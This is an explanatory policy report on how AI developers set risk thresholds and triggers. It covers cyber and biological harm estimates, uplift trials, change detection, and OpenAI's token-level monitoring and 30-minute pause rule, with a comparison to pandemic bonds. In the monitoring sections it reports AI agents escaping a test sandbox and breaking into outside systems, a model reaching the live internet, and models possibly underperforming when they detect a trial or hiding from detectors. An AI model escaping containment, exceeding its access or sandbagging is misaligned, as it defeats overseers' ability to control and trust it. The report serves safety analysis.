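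Across ten kinds of attack, AI adds an estimated $67.9 billion a year in harm to an assumed $500 billion without it. The $500 billion estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every other dollar figure rises or falls with it. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from phishing, common malware and other high-volume crime. The calculation doesn't account for defenders using AI against these attacks. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the harm from high-volume crime, the total added harm would fall to about $31 billion.

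The total also depends little on the indicator. It is $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack and $55.9 billion for one that succeeds in 2 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues therefore couldn't have derived their proposed trigger, the first completed attack, from the total. They justify it instead on the grounds that no model had completed the attack before 2026, and they would keep it even if the harm estimates changed. That is a reasonable basis for a warning, but it doesn't derive a test score from a tolerable level of harm, as the method was meant to do.

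### The harm levels in California's law

A developer needs a limit to turn expected harm into a decision. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion as a reference for the added harm under five kinds of release. All the figures in the table depend on their assumptions.

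| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, over the internet | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

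The comparison gives a threshold for the safeguards, which must cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion. Suppose identity checks let in 20 percent of would-be attackers, the version they can use has half the model's ability, usage limits halve the number of attacks, and monitoring misses 30 percent of what remains. Multiplying these gives exactly 1.5 percent, which leaves no room for stolen weights or hacked accounts. Vetted access meets the target in the table only because Anterola and colleagues assumed that it excludes nearly all low-skilled criminals, and they call for audits to measure how well such checks work. The target could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 7 percent, depending on how much cybercrime costs today.

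A larger problem with the comparison is that SB 53's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the statutory figure only as a rough reference. They estimate that only two of the ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion per success on average: disrupting critical infrastructure and compromising systems on a national scale. Their assumptions imply that a publicly available model would cause one additional success of either kind about every 380 years. Public release therefore looks 68 times too dangerous if the tolerance applies to total yearly harm, but a catastrophe looks remote if it applies to single disasters.

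The threshold also depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report released with the model, Anthropic describes a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths in a single incident. Anthropic said it had no capability threshold for cyberattacks mainly because it was unsure whether any cyberattack could do that much damage. That reason would be much weaker with a limit at least a hundred times lower, like California's.

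Working backwards from a limit on harm would give a threshold on the indicator itself. The two kinds of attack whose success rate comes from the simulated network would add $30 billion a year in harm if every extra attempt succeeded. Keeping their added harm below $1 billion a year requires a success rate below about 3 percent. A model at that limit would still fail all ten runs of the current test about 70 percent of the time, and testers would need around 90 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

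### Why biology has no usable threshold

In principle, the same formula applies to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. AI has so far helped mostly with knowledge. If a model doubles the chance of getting through the planning stage, it doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but that chance is still tiny as long as nearly everyone fails at the physical work. Anterola and colleagues warn that this is only partly reassuring. Someone with three independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10 percent chance of working, has a 27 percent chance that at least one will work. Laboratory automation may also make the physical stages easier.

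Analysts can correct a bad estimate about cyberattacks by comparing it with breach reports. For sophisticated biological attacks, experts have to estimate how a hypothetical attacker would fare. These attacks are too rare for data to show whether the experts are right about the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm.

A good test could compensate for some of this, but none combines room for higher scores, validation by others and relevance to the whole attack. The Virology Capabilities Test still had room for higher scores in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached about 57 percent, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card. Several companies use the test, but it covers only the practical knowledge needed for one stage of the attack. An older set of written questions about planning is saturated. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering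 the whole attack, but only Anthropic runs them and outsiders can't repeat them. No available test specifically covers the final release of a weapon.

Anterola and colleagues therefore specify only what a biological threshold would look like if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, with a range of uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated attacks. The trigger would fire if, for instance, at least one in ten simulations showed the chance of success more than doubling. The improvement would have to come from the stages that now stop attackers, because models already do well on planning. Nobody has published estimates for those stages that several companies accept. (For AI that automates research, which has no single path to harm that anyone can model, Anterola and colleagues use the speed of AI progress instead.)

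Even a finished threshold might be too lenient for California's SB 53, which counts more than 50 deaths as a catastrophe. The companies' biological thresholds, and the scenarios based on them, concern mass casualties. A trigger designed for attacks on that scale could miss a model that enables smaller attacks that the law still counts as catastrophes.

### A result of 1.97 against a signal at 2

The doubling in this proposal comes from Anthropic's virology uplift trials. Anthropic asked experts with PhD-level training to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group could use the model, while a control group had only the internet. Before the trial, Anthropic registered two results it would treat as an important signal: an average score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures per protocol, out of a possible 18.

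Claude Sonnet 3.7 multiplied the score by 1.32, Claude Opus 4 by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. With Opus 4.5, the experts averaged a score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures. The control group's average score was therefore about 0.339 (0.668 divided by 1.97). If it had been 0.334, the multiplier would have been exactly 2.

The trials also gave participants different amounts of time, two days for Opus 4 and four for Opus 4.5, and the control group did better with more time. Anthropic sensibly compared each model with its own control group, but this makes the limit of 2 harder to reach in the longer trial. A perfect score of 1 would have given a ratio of about 3.7 against the two-day group but only 2.9 against the four-day group, so the same ratio can represent different amounts of help in different trials.

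Small groups add much more uncertainty than that. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's results come from small samples and have no confidence intervals. An earlier Anthropic trial, on acquiring biological weapons, had 8 to 10 people per group, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). If the virology trial had 10 people per group and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.4 to 2.7. To distinguish 1.97 from 2 with the same confidence, Anthropic would need around 4,000 experts in each group.

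The rise from 1.82 to 1.97 could therefore be chance, and so could the later decline, when Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. A model may also help less than it could if it detects that it is in a trial. A result of 1.97 is almost as concerning as 2.03, but a developer that treats the threshold as exact would respond only to 2.03.

Anthropic did not intend the signal to decide the matter alone. It called both limits highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin the protocol, and noted that a written protocol may be a poor guide to work in a laboratory. It concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed its upper biological threshold, though this was "less clear" than it would have liked. The other signal may have come later, with Claude Mythos Preview, which averaged 4.3 critical failures (*Section 2*). That is below the limit of 4.5,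 assuming the scoring stayed the same. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the upper threshold either.

### Numbers or words

Developers have reasons to prefer thresholds described in words to numerical ones. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a numerical limit on risk is the measure most directly linked to harm, but that nobody can yet estimate the risk from AI reliably. Aviation regulators have crash records and well-understood kinds of failure to work from, which AI developers lack. The Forum therefore favours capability thresholds as a compromise, because a developer can test whether a model has a described ability even when the resulting risk is uncertain.

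Test scores can also give a false impression of precision. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the model scored 60 percent on questions about unusual biological engineering, compared with 14 percent for a group of biology PhDs. Anthropic says it doesn't know what a passing score should be, because nobody has worked out how scores on this test relate to the danger. It also worries that a model could pass an important threshold through a series of small increases without anyone noticing.

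A threshold defined in words lets the developer decide what it means after seeing the results. A model meets the lower of Anthropic's two biological thresholds if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes this threshold. It also said that many models already gave significant help with novel weapons if the upper threshold was read literally. Anthropic considered this reading a poor match for the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording.

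Two months later, the company had to apply the upper threshold to a stronger model. *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows that Anthropic judged the threshold not crossed, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. In the same passage, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true because the threshold concerns weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. But an outsider can't tell from the wording how much more help would have crossed the threshold. In September, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* described Anthropic's question as whether a well-resourced team could use the model to replace extremely specialised expertise. That is more specific than "significant help", but the review found that the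 answer depended heavily on evaluations carried out by people, which are hard to repeat for every model.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much room for judgment a threshold defined in words can leave. It was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic could confidently rule this out if a model scored below 0.6 on a set of research tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, so the company also relied on a survey in which none of 18 employees thought the model could do the job. For Opus 4.6, 5 of 16 employees initially answered that it could already replace such a researcher, or probably could within three months with better tools. Anthropic contacted those five, found that they had misread the question or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported a final count of zero. It describes no similar follow-up with the 11 who had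 said no. The corrections may all have been right, but rechecking only the worrying answers will tend to produce reassuring results.

A numerical threshold is harder to reinterpret afterwards than a qualitative one, and outsiders can challenge both the figure and the measurement. That is a strong reason to use numbers to decide when a developer must act, even if nobody can yet show that a given score corresponds to a given risk. The developer can still use judgment where the evidence is unclear, if it defines those cases in advance.

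Anthropic set two thresholds for its tasks on acquiring and designing a virus. A model scoring below 50 percent did not need stronger safeguards, one scoring above 80 percent did, and one scoring in between needed further evaluation. Opus 4.5 scored about 85 and 91 percent on the two tasks, and Anthropic released it with the stronger safeguards. With two thresholds, an error of a few points near either one moves a model into or out of further testing instead of switching the safeguards directly on or off.

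## Should a trigger be quick or accurate?

Further testing usually makes a trigger more accurate but always delays it. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. How long to wait depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how much another measurement would add to the evidence.

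### What each mistake costs

Suppose a developer has finished its tests and must either hold a model back or release it. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Holding the model back is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Releasing it is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost is p × M. Holding back is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

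hold the model back if p > F / (F + M)

If a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, the limit on the probability of harm is 1/21, or about 5 percent. The developer should then hold back even a model that is 94 percent likely to be harmless.

Under this rule, the decision depends on both the test result and how likely the developer thought danger was beforehand. Suppose a test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. If the developer put the chance of danger at 20 percent before the test, then out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. The test would leave 40 of those unflagged, along with 720 harmless ones. An unflagged model would therefore still have a 40/760, or 5.3 percent, chance of being dangerous, so the developer should hold it back. If the developer had instead put the chance at 0.5 percent, even a flagged model would have only a 3.9 percent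 chance of being dangerous, so the developer should release it.

The second case shows how easily a company could abuse the rule. If it starts with a low enough estimate of the danger, it can explain away a bad result, so it needs to put its estimate on record before the test.

The developer bears most of the cost of a false alarm, in lost sales, while most of the harm from a missed alarm falls on others. If the developer counts only a tenth of that harm, the ratio changes from 1:20 to 1:2 and the limit rises from 5 to 33 percent. It could then apply the rule correctly and still release a model with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the ratio.

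The rule assumes that the developer must decide now, but often the developer can run more tests first. If the model is already in use, it may cause harm while those tests run.

### What another week of evidence adds

Statisticians study this choice as sequential change detection. Measurements arrive one at a time, and at some unknown moment the process that produces them changes. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change and rarely before it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists uses from power networks to epidemics.

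The simplest method, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when the latest measurement passes a threshold. Most AI capability thresholds work roughly this way, since the developer judges each model on its own scores. The Shewhart chart is the best method for catching a change at the moment it happens, but it ignores all earlier measurements, so a run of slightly high values never triggers an alarm.

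The statistician E. S. Page fixed this with a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". For each measurement, the analyst calculates how many times more likely that value would be after the change than before it. The logarithm of this ratio is the evidence for a change, and it is negative when the value is more typical of the period before the change. The analyst keeps a running total of these logarithms, resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a set level.

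Suppose a company tracks how often its AI agents exceed their instructions each week. It rescales the weekly figure to have a normal average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and wants to detect a rise in the average to 1. If the figures are normally distributed, each week's evidence for a rise is that week's value minus 0.5. Four weeks at 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1 therefore contribute −0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.6. The running total, which can't fall below 0, is 0 after the first week, then 0.9, 1.3 and 2.9. None of the four values would set off a strict single-week alarm, but together they are fairly strong evidence of a rise.

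Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that there is a limit to how fast any such method can be. When false alarms are rare, the limit is approximately:

average delay = ln(average time between false alarms) / information per measurement

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the information is the average evidence that each measurement adds once the change has happened. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that making false alarms rarer requires accumulating more evidence before stopping, and each measurement adds a limited amount. Lorden measured worst-case delay, and Page's method reaches Lorden's limit as false alarms become rarer.

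In the weekly example, the information is half the square of the shift, or 0.5. The delay is 4.6/0.5, or about 9 weeks, with one false alarm per 100 weeks, and 6.9/0.5, or about 14 weeks, with one per 1,000 weeks. The formula leaves out smaller terms, and a closer approximation gives shorter delays. The table compares both with a single-week alarm.

| Average time between false alarms | CUSUM delay, by the formula | CUSUM delay, closer approximation | Delay if only the latest week counts |
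|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weeks | 9 weeks | 6 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 1,000 weeks | 14 weeks | 10 to 11 weeks | 55 weeks |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five weeks of delay with the running total, but about 44 with the single-week alarm. Much of the apparent conflict between speed and accuracy therefore comes from ignoring earlier measurements.

Small changes remain hard to detect with any method. A shift half as large carries a quarter of the information, so the formula gives a delay four times as long. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th measurement. With an alarm level of 2, CUSUM detects the rise 60 measurements later. A level of 1 would be faster, but it raises a false alarm at measurement 112.

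The basic theory also assumes that the analyst knows how large the change will be and that the measurements are independent. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes how he relaxed the first assumption by using a version of CUSUM based on whichever size of change best fits the data. To first order, not knowing the size adds no delay. Later work extended his limit to some kinds of dependent data. These extensions don't solve the added problem in AI that scores normally rise from one model to the next and nobody knows exactly what a normal rise looks like.

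The number of measurements matters even more. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies the theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up as it writes. The signals contain about 3.5 units of information per token, seven times as much as a week's figure in the example above. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a delay of just over one token. A capability test, by contrast, gives one result per model. If a company releases a major model every two months, waiting for six results takes a year. Running totals therefore suit the monitoring of models in use, but a capability trigger needs much more information from each test.

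### When the indicator is the speed of progress

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for AI that automates AI research, based on how fast a company's models improve. It fires when progress has been at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They take the factor of five from OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI and interpret that threshold's "several months" as three.

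They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. The index can stay useful as individual benchmarks saturate, because Epoch can add harder ones. The rate of progress is the gain in score between two of a company's leading models, divided by the time between their releases. Anthropic's baseline is the rise from 122 points for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 357 days, or about 16.4 points a year.

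Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. How fast that progress was depends on the starting point:

| Compared with | Days between releases | Points gained | Points per year | Multiple of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 9 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 16 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 407 | 23 | 20.6 | 1.26 |

Anterola and colleagues calculated the first two rows and concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The 61-day figure would not have counted even if it had reached 5, because it covers less than three months. The third row applies the same formula to a longer period, over which Anthropic's progress looks only slightly faster than its trend. The company had gained just 7 points in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the later jump may have been catching up.

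Short periods also magnify errors in the scores, which Anterola and colleagues had to extract somewhat imprecisely from Anthropic's report. If each score could be wrong by one point, the 61-day multiple could be from 2.6 to 4.0, compared with 2.3 to 3.0 for the 134-day multiple.

Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, the measure would detect faster progress late. Mythos Preview did not exist while Anthropic was making the progress that led to it, so its score reflects the work of staff and earlier models. If Mythos Preview speeds up research, that will first show in the score of a later model. The three-month minimum adds to the delay. A company progressing at five times its trend makes 15 months of normal progress in three months, so it is a year ahead of that trend by the time the trigger can first fire. Anterola and colleagues accept the delay because they want a minimum standard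 that every company could adopt, but the delay makes the trigger a poor source of early warning.

Using release dates also makes the multiple depend on when a company chooses to release a model. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview three months later, the multiple would have been about 1.6 instead of 2.66, even though the model was the same. A company could delay a release to avoid the trigger, and one that delayed out of caution would hide its own acceleration. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date training ended, though that may require an outside audit. They also want the baseline to stay fixed. If the company kept updating it, each fast new model would raise the trend, and steady acceleration might never count as a break from it.

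In the April 2026 version of its policy, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling of the rate of progress, which it defines as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times more effective in one year, because the yearly gains multiply.

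Progress at twice the trend for a year puts a company one year ahead of schedule, and so does progress at five times the trend for three months. The main advantage of Anthropic's version is that it also applies if the company expects a doubling, so it can fire before the extra progress has happened. On the figures above, Mythos Preview was past double the trend over 61 and 134 days, but well short of it over 407 days.

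Anthropic's threshold also requires it to be plausible that the doubling is largely due to the automation of research, rather than to causes such as more staff or computing power. This prevents a false alarm when a company buys more chips. But it takes time to establish, and most of the evidence is company records on staff, computing and the use of AI. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether computing power grew unusually fast, but argue that faster progress would justify extra safeguards whatever caused it.

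Each position makes sense for a different purpose. Defenders have less time to fix software vulnerabilities whether the speed-up comes from more chips or from automated AI research. The cause matters more for predicting what comes next, because AI that improves AI can keep accelerating progress, while a single large purchase of chips speeds it up once. A company could reasonably start modest preparations when progress speeds up, and halt development only if automation is a plausible cause.

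### Combining a quick test with a slow one

A quick test can lead to a slower one, as with Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and OpenAI's "deep dives". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that models had begun to improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so OpenAI built automated tests that could keep pace. The company uses the deep dives to check that those tests measure the right things.

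Suppose a quick test flags 95 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of harmless ones. Every flagged model then goes through a slow study that confirms 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the two stages together catch 85.5 percent of dangerous models and wrongly restrict only 1.5 percent of harmless ones. The developer avoids the slow study for most harmless models. But using both stages misses more dangerous models than either test would alone, so the quick test needs to be very sensitive.

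The benefit also depends on what happens between the alert and the confirmation. If the developer releases the model during a three-month confirmation study, a dangerous model is available for three months. If the developer waits, 30 percent of harmless models are delayed by three months. A limited release to a few vetted customers can reduce both the access to dangerous models and the delay of harmless ones.

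Funders can split a payment in the same way, as some disaster funds do. Suppose a foundation budgets $10 million per alert for defences against AI cyberattacks and expects two out of three alerts to be false. If it pays the full amount at each alert, it spends $20 million on false alarms for every real one. If it pays $1 million at each alert, so that defenders can start hiring and preparing early, and the rest only after confirmation, it spends $2 million on false alarms.

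Two tests can also run side by side, and the rule for combining their results matters a great deal. The next table covers two hypothetical, independent tests that each flag 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. The last two columns show the average penalty for mistakes per model, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed alarm as 20.

| The trigger fires if | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Average cost if 1% of models are dangerous | Average cost if 5% are dangerous |
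|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single test flags the model | 80% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Either of two tests flags it | 96% | 19% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Both tests flag it | 64% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.37 |

If a flag from either test is enough to set off the trigger, the trigger misses only the dangerous models that both tests miss, or 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). It also flags 19 percent of harmless models, since only 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) pass both tests. If both tests must flag a model, the trigger catches 64 percent of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.8) and flags 1 percent of harmless ones (0.1 × 0.1).

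With the losses assumed here, requiring both tests has a lower expected loss than accepting either one if fewer than about 2.7 percent of models are dangerous, and a higher expected loss if more are. As models improve, more of them may be dangerous, so a trigger that starts by requiring both tests may later need to require only one.

The choice also affects speed, because a trigger that needs only one of the two results can fire as soon as the quicker test finishes, while one that needs both must wait for the slower test. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks applies if a model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires both the doubling and a plausible link to automation, so doubt about either one can delay the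 decision.

These percentages hold only if the tests fail for different reasons. Two tests that rely on the same poor prompting, or that a model recognises in the same way, may miss the same dangerous models. If their errors coincide completely, the trigger still catches only 80 percent. A set of written questions is therefore better paired with a trial with human participants than with a second set of written questions, even if the second set is more accurate than the trial.

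### Safety margins and models nobody can rule out

The safety margin that Karnofsky calls a buffer has to be larger when the indicator moves faster. Suppose safeguards take six months to build and testing takes two, so the trigger has to give eight months' warning. At Anthropic's baseline of 16.4 index points a year, it should fire about 11 points below the dangerous level. At the pace between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the index would rise those 11 points in three months, and eight months' warning would need a margin of 29 points. A fixed margin therefore gives less warning when progress speeds up, which is when the warning matters most.

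Triggers also need a margin when measurements are uncertain. The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose for simulated attacks uses the lower end of the estimated success rate, so it fires only when there is evidence that the model can succeed. A more cautious developer would use the upper end and keep the safeguards until there was evidence that the model could not succeed. The upper end is still 31 percent after a model fails in all ten of ten runs.

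Some developers now take the cautious approach and treat a model as over the threshold whenever they can't rule out that it is, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's biological abilities. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 with the cyberattack abilities of its Astra model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, although it had not formally classified the model as Critical. While the evaluation continued, it paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical level during development as well as before release, so waiting for a final result could have left Astra poorly protected while it was still being developed.

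The rule for weighing the two errors supports this default when tests are weak. If releasing a harmful model is 20 times as bad as holding back a harmless one, a model has to be about 95 percent likely to be harmless before release makes sense, and the earlier example showed that passing a mediocre test may not establish that. The default also gives the developer a reason to improve its tests, because better evidence of safety is the only way to lift the restrictions.

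However, "cannot rule out" needs a numerical limit. No test brings the probability of danger down to zero, so a strict reading would restrict every model, while a loose one would let the company decide when it feels sure enough. A limit such as a 5 percent chance of danger would avoid both problems, though experts would still have to estimate that chance. Once most new models fall under the default, it also no longer separates models that probably have the dangerous ability from those that only might. The default works best with safeguards that do little harm when applied unnecessarily, such as stronger security and monitoring. A long halt in development does much more harm if it proves unnecessary, so it should require a higher probability of danger.

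### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced a much faster trigger after AI agents in its cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring system, which tracks what a model does during training and testing instead of estimating what it could do.

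The system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

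The system needs stages because it makes so many measurements. If a detector wrongly flagged one token in a million, a run of a billion tokens would produce 1,000 false flags. If the investigators dismissed 99 percent of them, staff would still have to deal with 10. A sensitive detector that could stop training by itself would do so constantly, and a thorough investigator would be too expensive to run on every token.

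OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with rewards, and for evaluations, when either involves tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so the overall amount of computing power needed for monitoring is unknown.

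This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the cost rule suggests it should. Pausing a training run for a few hours does little harm compared with letting a model attack outside systems. If a breach is 1,000 times as harmful as a pause, staff should stop the run even when the chance of a breach is only 0.1 percent. The rule is weakest when someone decides whether to dismiss an alert, since the research team may be keen to finish its run. The requirement for conclusive evidence helps only if staff apply it strictly when a 30-minute deadline expires.

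The evidence of how well the system performs comes from OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July incident with the new safeguards. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what it needed to catch.

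A better test came from a real breach in September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The same report describes a control system that can block further output from a research model within 35 seconds of a stop order. The hour allowed for the alert and human review is the longest part of the response under these targets.

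An hour is fast enough for an attack that takes more than a day, as July's did, but too slow for one that takes ten minutes. The first 30 minutes begin only when the system detects something, so they don't limit the delay for a model that hides its behaviour from the detectors. The trigger also responds only to misconduct already under way, so companies still need capability tests to give them the months of notice required to build new safeguards.

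Nobody outside OpenAI can judge the trigger's accuracy either. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the company has not published how many false alerts have led it to stop work. If the number is high, the system's real overhead is well above 20 percent, and staff may start to assume that each new alert is false.

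## How have pre-agreed funding triggers worked outside AI?

Aid agencies, insurers and bank regulators tied money to measured triggers years before AI developers wrote any. A United Nations flood scheme in Bangladesh paid out early, but payments from the World Bank's pandemic bonds came late. In Switzerland, a regulator wiped out Credit Suisse's emergency bonds when the indicator named in them was still about twice the level it had to fall to for a write-off.

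### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, donors were slow to raise money while the cost of containing the disease grew. To avoid a repeat, the World Bank arranged money in advance. In June 2017, it announced the sale of $320 million in bonds and $105 million in derivatives (World Bank, 2017). Investors earned interest of 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate on the safer Class A bonds and 11.1 points above it on the riskier Class B. In exchange, they would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met certain conditions, and the money would go to the world's poorest countries.

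A parametric insurance contract pays when measured quantities reach set values, so nobody has to assess the damage first. A brochure promised payment "within days of an outbreak", according to Ritchie and Plant's critique for the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions, all of which had to hold at once:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
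- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank, a group that includes China.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 percent of the reported cases.
- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially, according to AIR Worldwide, the firm that had modelled the risk for the sale.

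The World Bank's account and *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a running record of the deal by the trade publication Artemis, show how these conditions worked during the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Date | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Official start of the outbreak | 0 |
| 26 February 2020 | China has 2,715 deaths | 57 |
| 27 February | Iran reports 26 deaths | 58 |
| 24 March | The 12 weeks end | 84 |
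| 9 April | AIR finds the growth condition unmet | 100 |
| 17 April | AIR's second report finds every condition met | 108 |
| 27 April | The facility's governing body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached those countries | 274 |

Deaths in China had passed the limit by late February and, based on Iran's own figures, the outbreak also appeared to have met the condition on spread. The 12-week rule then delayed the payout for almost four more weeks. By 22 March, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 292,142 cases and 12,784 deaths across 187 countries and territories, according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond*.

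The growth condition took another 24 days to meet. AIR compared each week's cases with the next week's and reported three days after the second week ended, so even a clear result would have taken 17 days. AIR applied the rule correctly. The first result was negative partly, Artemis suggests, because the rule combined China, where new cases were falling, with other borrowing countries, where they were rising. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank’s pandemic* reported this result after the worldwide death toll had passed 100,000.

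Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, explains that a growth test can be useful because case reports fluctuate a great deal early in an outbreak and a longer wait gives a more stable picture. An extra condition also lowers the premium by making a payout less likely. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the growth test, since it made their own risk harder to judge. He adds that a slightly different path of reported cases could easily have prevented the payout.

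The wait was expensive because the cost of responding to an outbreak can grow quickly. WHO estimated that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. The estimated cost therefore doubled about every 18 days on average. At that rate, the cost would nearly triple in the final four weeks of the 12-week wait, while the payout stayed fixed.

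The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases when the trigger fired, or 0.62 percent of the global total, so by that measure the money came early. But 59 of those countries had already reported cases, as Meenan notes, and countries with little testing probably missed many more. The World Bank did not finish transferring the money until September. *The World Bank's Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*, by the bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, judged the facility's funding "small and not rapid".

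The payout was the maximum for a coronavirus, made up of all $150 million of Class B and a sixth of the $275 million in Class A, counting bonds and derivatives together. It averaged about $3 million per country. The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums, but Ritchie and Plant reply that winning a lottery doesn't make the ticket a good purchase. In their view, the World Bank could easily have carried the risk itself, and it had committed money to poor countries before the bonds paid. The World Bank let the scheme lapse in July 2020.

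### The Ebola outbreak that didn't count

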